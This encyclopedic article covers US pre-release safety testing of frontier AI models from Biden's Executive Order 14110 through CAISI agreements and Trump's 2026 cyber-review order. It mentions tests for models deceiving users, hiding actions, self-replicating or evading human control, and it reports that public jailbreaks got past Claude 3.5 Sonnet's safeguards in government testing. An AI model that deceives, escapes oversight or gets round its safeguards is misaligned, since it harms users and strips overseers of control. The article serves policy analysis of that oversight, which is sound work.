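# Voluntary and mandatory safety testing of frontier AI models before release in the United States since 2025

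## What testing before release involves, and what federal rules required before 2025

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Pre-deployment testing measures what such a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before people outside the developer can use it. Since January 2025 the United States has had no standing federal rule requiring developers to report the results, and the government has relied mainly on agreements with the companies. The earlier rules required less than many accounts suggest, which matters for judging how well this approach has worked and whether a legal duty to test would have worked better.

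### What the tests measure

Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or whether it can find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. Others measure safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers attack these with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to extract answers the model should withhold. Other tests check whether the model deceives its users, hides its actions from them or copies itself to other machines. Such behavior matters most in AI agents, which are models that use tools to take actions over many steps with little human input, because an agent can cause harm that nobody asked for. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm.

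The developer usually tests first because it controls access to the model. It may also let a third-party evaluator, an organisation independent of both the company and the government, test the model. Government testers generally have less access than the developer, but they can use classified information about weapons and attacks.

In autumn 2024, for example, the US AI Safety Institute (a Commerce Department office) and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US institute gave the model 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. It solved 13 of them (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 35%. In agent tasks, the testers put the model in a virtual environment with software tools and let it work until it succeeded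 or ran out of steps.

Such results depend a good deal on how testers set up the model. On multiple-choice questions about biological research, Claude mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes scored above them when the US institute gave it access to bioinformatics software. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and a longer test might have found more.

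A testing regime can be voluntary in some respects and mandatory in others. A law might require a company to test its model but let it keep the results private, or leave testing optional but require the company to hand over any results it has. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the developer must test, whether it must show anyone the results, whether anyone can stop the release, and what happens if the developer refuses. A full licensing system, in which the government must approve each model before release, usually requires the developer to test and share the results, and allows the release to be stopped. No federal rule before 2025 went that far.

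### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where existing law gives the president that power. To bind AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president take a broad range of actions to secure what the national defence needs from industry. Section 705 of the act lets the president require reports and records from any person, including for studies of what American industry can supply.

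Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if their developers added safeguards.

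Because it is hard to know before training whether a model will have such abilities, the order used computing power as the threshold until Commerce wrote better criteria. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. A computing cluster counted as large if its machines sat in one data centre on a fast enough network and it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are slower.

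Companies above the line had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model weights (the parameters, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model), and how the company protected them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve its performance or security;
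- any large computing cluster, with its location and total computing power. This last item applied to anyone who acquired, built or possessed one, whether or not they developed models.

Companies were to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Until that guidance existed, a company had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This was a duty to disclose tests, so a company that had run none on those subjects would have had no results to report. The duty began with training rather than release, so it also covered models that a company kept for its own use, although the list contained little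 about what a model did once it was in use.

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. On 26 January 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University around the same time that companies would tell the government whenever they trained a new large language model and would share the safety data for review. She did not say what action might follow from the review, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Commerce officials reported in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had responded, notifying them of red-team results, training plans and large clusters.

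### The proposed rule of September 2024

The survey collected information only once, but the order called for it "on an ongoing basis", so the bureau proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Any American company or person carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have to email the bureau every quarter. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify any further point. For seven quarters, a company that stopped such work would have to keep confirming that it had stopped.

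The topics followed the order, but also included an open-ended one covering other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The bureau could also go beyond the list. Bullock (2024), writing for the Institute for Law & AI in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, said this would give the bureau very broad and flexible powers to gather information, and that its questions might change as AI capabilities advanced. Bullock contrasted this with the companies' earlier voluntary pledges, under which they chose what to share and when.

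The programme would have been small at first. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, that the threshold of 10^26 operations was above "all or virtually all models in use", and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours or so a year on the paperwork. Officials would have kept the answers confidential, so the public would have learned nothing directly. The proposal also did not tie reports to a model's release date. The bureau would usually have known about a large training run before it began, but a company could have tested a finished model and released it between two quarterly notices.

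The leading developers did not object to reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer and secure handling of the data, while OpenAI wanted the bureau to request only standardised information relevant to national security. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced technology, sought stricter requirements. In its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, it asked that companies disclose unforeseen behaviour in their systems within a week of discovering it.

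The serious opposition concerned presidential power. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden was overextending a statute meant for supply and production crises by using it to regulate AI, and that Congress had given the president no such authority. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation similarly called the act an emergency law unfit for this kind of peacetime use. Bullock accepted that the use was new. Earlier administrations had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys that ended in an industry report, while this collection would have had no end date. But the section's wording is broad, Congress has widened "national defense" to include matters such as critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the act well outside arms production, for example to supply California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.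 On the text alone, Bullock seems to have the stronger argument. Whether a president should base a permanent reporting system on a Korean War statute is a separate question, and Bullock too would have preferred an act of Congress.

The dispute appears never to have reached a judge. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which draws on a copy from November 2024. President Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025. The quarterly system so seems never to have got beyond a proposal, and the compulsory reporting that did take place was based on the order and the January 2024 survey.

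### The agreements of August 2024

The government's own testing developed separately and was voluntary. On 29 August 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on evaluation, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

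The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden issued that October, made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for "voluntary" testing before and after release. It set a target of preliminary tests on at least two frontier models within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests were to cover help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the automated development of other models with such abilities. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy were to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks, and company participation in those was also voluntary.

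The American and British institutes then published two evaluations before the end of the year. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they examined biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. For OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered the first three and gave OpenAI their initial findings before release. Neither evaluation had a separate part on the model's own conduct, although the memorandum and the reporting duty both touched on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later noted that the agreements did not include every frontier company and made no provision for public transparency about the tests. The agreements therefore did not guarantee that the institutes would publish results for later models.

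### How the regime answers the four questions

Neither the order nor the agreements expressly required companies to test. The order called for results from tests based on NIST's guidance, which could imply a duty to run those tests, but Commerce described the risk-management frameworks that NIST and the institute published as voluntary. The order's opening principles included the need for evaluations before AI systems go into use, but those principles guided federal agencies.

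The order did require companies above the threshold to give their test results to the Commerce Department in confidence. Under the agreements, the government produced its own findings and passed them to the developer.

Under either arrangement, nobody but the developer could stop a release. If the institute concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the memorandum provided for it to send the developer its findings and recommendations. In the Claude test, the US institute used publicly available jailbreaks to get past the built-in safeguards it tested in most cases, and Anthropic had the institutes' findings before it released the model. This does not prove that the release was a mistake, since the institutes stressed that a developer may have other defences against misuse and noted that the same weakness was well documented in other companies' models.

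A company could be penalised for refusing to report required information but, as far as the public terms show, not for pulling out of its agreement with the institute. Section 705, listed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, provides for a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both for anyone who wilfully fails to supply required information. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so enforcement would have had to rely mainly on the court order and the threat of prison.

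A legal duty to report test results, training plans, security measures and computing clusters ended in January 2025. Government testing was already voluntary, and no release had needed approval, so calling the change a move "from mandated to voluntary testing" overstates it. The mistake also appears in otherwise careful legal writing. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting, and Linklaters (2026), another firm, wrote that it had imposed "testing and reporting requirements". The Trump administration, which opposed the order, was more exact in its plan of July 2025. It objected to the regulation that might have followed, writing that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

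## 2025 to spring 2026: the reporting duty ends and agreements take its place

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among the 78 Biden-era actions he revoked. Trump cited diversity programmes, border policy and the cost of climate rules, among other reasons for the revocations as a whole, but gave no reason specific to AI.

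The revocation removed the instruction for the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers, but it left the Defense Production Act unchanged. A president could in principle use the same power again as long as Congress keeps the act in force. Trump also told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The review included the October 2024 memorandum on voluntary testing, and therefore the testing programme it set out.

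Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), credits this order with revoking Executive Order 14110, but the order's own text refers to 14110 as already revoked. Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House that March, printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025), attributes the revocation to the order of 20 January.

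The second order required three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under 14110. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered a new policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". An agency that could not do this immediately had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. The quarterly reporting rule needed none of these steps because it was still only a proposal. Trump gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan for the new policy.

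### The administration's reasons

The administration mainly argued that Biden's approach would slow American companies down. In the January fact sheet, the White House called the requirements of 14110 "unnecessarily burdensome" and warned that they would stifle innovation and threaten the country's technological lead. For the reporting duty, that criticism is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's own low estimates of the paperwork. It is more persuasive as a worry about where the duty might lead, because the proposed rule's questions were open-ended and a government that hears of every large training run in advance is better placed to restrict one later. The administration applied the same argument to state rules. In the Action Plan, as AGORA reproduces it, officials wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". They wanted to keep federal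 AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws".

A second complaint was ideological. Trump wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. This complaint applied more to other parts of federal AI policy, such as NIST's voluntary risk management framework, from which the plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. It had little to do with red-team results on biological weapons or software vulnerabilities.

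The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It also said that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Because American companies were ahead, the dangers in their models would probably indicate what foreign adversaries would soon have. This reasoning gives the government a strong interest in testing models even if it never intends to regulate them.

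### A new name and a new mission

Lutnick announced CAISI's new name and mission on 3 June 2025. The centre stayed inside NIST, and its core work was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it would lead unclassified evaluations and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

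Biden's memorandum covered testing for autonomous malicious behaviour and the automated development of dangerous models. Lutnick's list of tasks for American models includes neither, though the words "such as" left room for them. The list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with AI systems made by adversaries. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service described an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. The distinction between safety and security matters most for AI agents.

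Several of CAISI's new tasks concerned foreign competition. It was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system, or hidden triggers that change its behaviour). It was also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI therefore had to test companies' products, serve as their main contact in government, and defend them from foreign regulators. That is an awkward combination for a tester, particularly one that depends on the companies for access, but it is not evidence that CAISI was lenient with any of them.

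### What the Action Plan asked for

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. Those on frontier models put CAISI in charge of evaluating these models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers, with help from agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks. Federal agencies were to prioritise hiring leading AI researchers, and to keep building and updating their own national security tests. CAISI would also work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding and controlling AI systems, and help organise a hackathon in which academics would look for security flaws in the systems and test how well people can control them.

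All of these were instructions or suggestions to government bodies, and none required a developer to hand over a model or a test result. The plan came closest to compulsion in a single sentence, which said that regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations to apply existing law. That could eventually matter for a medical product that contains a frontier model, for example, but it does not cover the release of the model itself. The plan described the decision whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download as "fundamentally up to the developer".

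Elsewhere in the same document, the administration proposed a binding requirement. Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the document called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This is a lighter measure than a rule for private companies, since an institution can avoid it by giving up the funding. Still, the passage shows that officials recognised the weakness of unenforced promises in guarding against engineered pathogens, one of the main risks that frontier model tests are meant to measure.

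Evaluations themselves had support in both parties. In December 2024, a House task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu published 89 recommendations on AI. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) later listed advancing AI evaluations among the points on which the task force and the Action Plan agreed.

### How a CAISI agreement works

On 5 May 2026, CAISI gave the fullest public description of how the testing works when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers give the centre access to a model before its public release, and CAISI may assess it again afterwards. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings,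 which goes beyond the unclassified work that Lutnick had described a year earlier.

Developers frequently give testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or has only been trained to refuse. An attacker who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights would be stopped only if the model lacks the skill. To measure how well the safeguards hold, testers also need the version the company intends to release.

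CAISI's findings are supposed to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to change and whether to delay release. In the one public example from 2025, CAISI and its British counterpart, by then called the AI Security Institute, found security problems in OpenAI and Anthropic systems. NIST (2025) reported in September that both companies had made concrete improvements as a result, and referred readers to the companies' own blogs for details. This is good evidence that the tests can find real flaws and that a willing developer will fix them. But the developers wrote the public account, and readers cannot check whether they left out any findings.

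NIST's May announcement contains no minimum period of access, no confidentiality terms and no rule about what CAISI may publish. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models, and the total appears to mix tests before and after release. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of each company's models CAISI tested before release, or how often a result changed a company's plans.

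The agreements gave the government a closer look at fewer companies than the reporting duty had. Officials could run their own tests instead of relying on the developers' results, and if necessary they could test models without safeguards and use classified information. But the duty had applied to every company above the computing threshold, and besides tests it had covered training plans, security and computing clusters. NIST mentioned "information-sharing" in its announcement but none of those three subjects.

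### Testing models without an agreement

CAISI needs no permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. It can run the model on its own machines, remove the safeguards and publish what it finds. It has published evaluations of models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), without an agreement with either. According to AGORA's copy, the Action Plan encouraged this kind of work by recommending that CAISI study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and publish the results "as appropriate". The recommendation on evaluating American developers' models for national security risks includes no similar provision for publishing results.

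The public can therefore have more government test results on Chinese models than on American ones, even though far more of its institutions may rely on the American models. These tests also come too late to affect a release. CAISI can warn American users about a flaw in a downloadable model, but it cannot get the developer to fix the copies people already have.

A closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, is harder to examine than an open one. After its release, CAISI could test it as a customer, with the safeguards on and the developer able to monitor the tests. To test it before release or without safeguards, CAISI needs the developer's cooperation.

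### Who signed, and the pressure on Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the government in August 2024. Both agreements remained in place after the change of government, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, more than 15 months after the reporting duty ended. Until then, the government had announced testing agreements with only OpenAI and Anthropic.

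The May agreements raised the number of major developers covered from two to five, but the legal basis stayed the same. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) overstated the break when it described them as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Lutnick had given CAISI the job of making such agreements in June 2025, the Action Plan had repeated it a month later, and the work with OpenAI and Anthropic had continued in between.

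Meta was then the only major American developer outside the arrangement. Outsiders could download and test the Llama models that had made Meta's name in AI, but its new flagship model, Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. In late June the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models for review. Meta's spokesperson, Francis Brennan, told the paper that the company shared the administration's goals and said, "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon." The Commerce Department's spokesman confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements, according to Quartz (2026).

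Meta had so far faced no formal penalty for staying out. But in the same month the government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and an executive order of 2 June had invited developers to submit certain models for up to 30 days of review. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) called the reviews voluntary "at least in name" and saw the invitation as the softer end of a range of measures. This view has some merit, because a company deciding whether to sign could see that the government was prepared to restrict a model already on the market, and that refusing to cooperate might not keep officials away from its products. However, the reporting does not show that anyone threatened Meta with an order like Anthropic's.

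## April to October 2026: a voluntary review before release, under unpublished rules

On 7 April 2026, four weeks before CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to put it on sale. It is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic argued that attackers would misuse the model if it were available to everyone.

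Anthropic instead shared Mythos with more than 40 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws first (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026). Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) lists the main partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for using the model, and by early June it had added another 150 organisations to the programme.

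Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's Mythos model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, Associated Press). No federal rule had required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and none gave the government a say in which banks or software makers received it. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose".

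### The order Trump did not sign

By May the White House had drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full text, which made the review voluntary and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. This was much weaker than the oversight some officials had likened to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. CNN reported a push for about 14 days instead, according to New Kerala (2026).

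Trump was due to sign the draft in the Oval Office on 21 May, with technology executives present, but he cancelled. Accounts of the reasons differ. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI. Politico also reported that the leading chief executives could not attend. Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might later become compulsory. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of the American lead. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders, by contrast, had urged him to sign and asked for more oversight.

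On 2 June Trump signed an order nearly identical to the draft, without a ceremony. The main change was a shorter review window, cut from 90 days to 30. The order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted, acting through the director of NIST, whom the draft had already listed. The shorter window addressed the complaint about delay. Sacks had also worried that a voluntary review might become mandatory, and the wording on that point stayed the same.

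### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. They were the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

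They first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order is slightly unclear about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has crossed it. Lawyers and critics generally read the order as giving the director at least the second power.

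Under Biden's order, a developer could work out in advance whether a training run would exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it cannot calculate whether its model will pass the new secret test. However, a capability test measures the danger more directly and can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for sorting systems by risk.

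The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and the government's use of the model during this time. The developer and the government can jointly choose which trusted partners get early access, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

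Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although much of the press coverage describes them as coming before public release. The order sets no interval between the two releases. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would still be within the terms.

The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government gets access first. Its immediate purpose is to let defenders, such as utilities and banks, repair their systems before attackers get an equally capable model. Section 2 of the order serves the same purpose. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and it directs CISA to help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools. The White House said on the day of signing that it was "NOT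 conducting oversight of all new models", and called such oversight government overreach.

Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause is narrower than a ban on such requirements because it leaves every other federal power unchanged, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

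### An imaginary model

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model and wants to use the process in autumn 2026. The dates below are invented, but the steps follow the order.

- 1 September: The developer asks officials whether the model is covered. They have no deadline for answering. The NSA would presumably have to run its benchmark at this point, so some government testing could take place before the 30-day window opens.
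- 15 September: The NSA's director, after consulting the other officials, decides that the model is above the threshold.
- 20 September: The government gets access, because the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners on 20 October. Over the next 30 days officials test the model, and they and the developer agree on a list of partners, perhaps including a bank and an electricity company.
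- 20 October: The partners receive the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems.
- 17 November: The developer releases the model to the public, 58 days after government access began. It chose this date itself, and it could have released the model on 21 October.

If officials found on 10 October that the model's safeguards were easy to defeat, they could tell the developer and ask it to wait, but the order would not require it to do so. The developer could also withdraw at any stage or never start the process.

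The order is therefore voluntary on all four questions about a testing regime. The developer does not have to test its model or show anyone any test results. Nobody can use the order to stop a release, and there is no penalty for refusing to take part. Biden's order had made sharing results a legal duty. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". That fairly describes the change in attitude, but Trump did not bring back the reporting duty.

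### What the order leaves out

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, so the government has two voluntary channels with different lead agencies. Under Trump's order, the lead agencies consult several bodies, including CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

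AI agents are mentioned only in section 4, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. The section does not address agents that break into computers without being told to. The benchmark could show that a model has the skill to do this, but a measure of skill alone would not show how likely the model is to do it unprompted.

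The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review's coverage could suffer if major companies stayed out, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations, which leaves it unclear how agencies will pay for the new work. Collecting sensitive details of the most capable models in federal systems would also create a target for hackers.

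The order also does not apply to internal deployment. The 30-day window is counted back from a planned release to partners, so a company that used a model only for its own research would have no date to count from. It could run the model as an agent on its own computers for months before asking whether the model was covered.

The order also does not require any results to be made public. The government is to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The public may even learn less than before. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's public evaluations were one of the few ways outsiders could see how government testers work.

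### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies at the White House, including those three, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself.

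Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives these main points:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms.
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
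- During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and there are limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Companies should preferably submit models that are close to public release.

If this is accurate, the framework's "national security risks" could include biological weapons, while the order's threshold concerns cyber capabilities. The framework also excludes open models, whereas the order treats open and closed models alike. The exclusion makes sense for open models already released, and for Chinese ones, whose developers have little reason to volunteer. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. The exclusion is harder to defend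 for American open models that have not yet been released, because their developers cannot fix or recall the copies after release.

Nolan reads the limit on employees' access as restricting the developer's own staff while the government examines the model. That would be the first federal limit of any kind on a company's use of its own unreleased model, but the reported wording does not make clear whose employees it covers. Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would last no longer than the review, and because the government prefers nearly finished models, a company's staff could have used the model for months before the review began. Testing a nearly finished model lets testers see the safeguards that users will face, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems.

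The companies themselves have had trouble working out the rules. Officials did not let attendees at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory. In September a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling the industry, "you know what I mean". Companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models, and a White House official said work on implementation was continuing. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

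Coverage up to mid-October does not appear to name any model that has gone through the finished framework, though several went through some form of government review before it existed. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned to the market after the company and the government worked on their security; OpenAI's GPT-5.6; and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said in July it had given to the government before release. These cases show that the leading developers were willing to cooperate, or thought it wise to, but not how well the August rules work.

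### Who judges, and who gets early access

The order gives its central decision to an intelligence agency, the NSA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) contrasts this with giving it to a civilian body such as NIST. There are practical reasons to choose the NSA, which knows a great deal about how attackers break into systems and whose staff can work with classified information. But its director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and outsiders cannot check either step. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch errors.

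Liu proposes that research centres with long-standing federal contracts, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would add time and cost. The delay would matter more in a 30-day window than in the draft's 90-day one, but the centres could at least check the benchmark before any model arrived. This seems a good way to get an independent check without publishing the test.

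The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the general aim of secure innovation and stronger infrastructure. Partners get an early look at a commercially valuable tool as well as a chance to repair their systems. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the government could approve the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute similarly worried that officials could "weaponize" the NSA's discretion against a company they were fighting, such as Anthropic. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does. It is hard to see a security reason against this, since the criteria would reveal very little about the classified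 benchmark.

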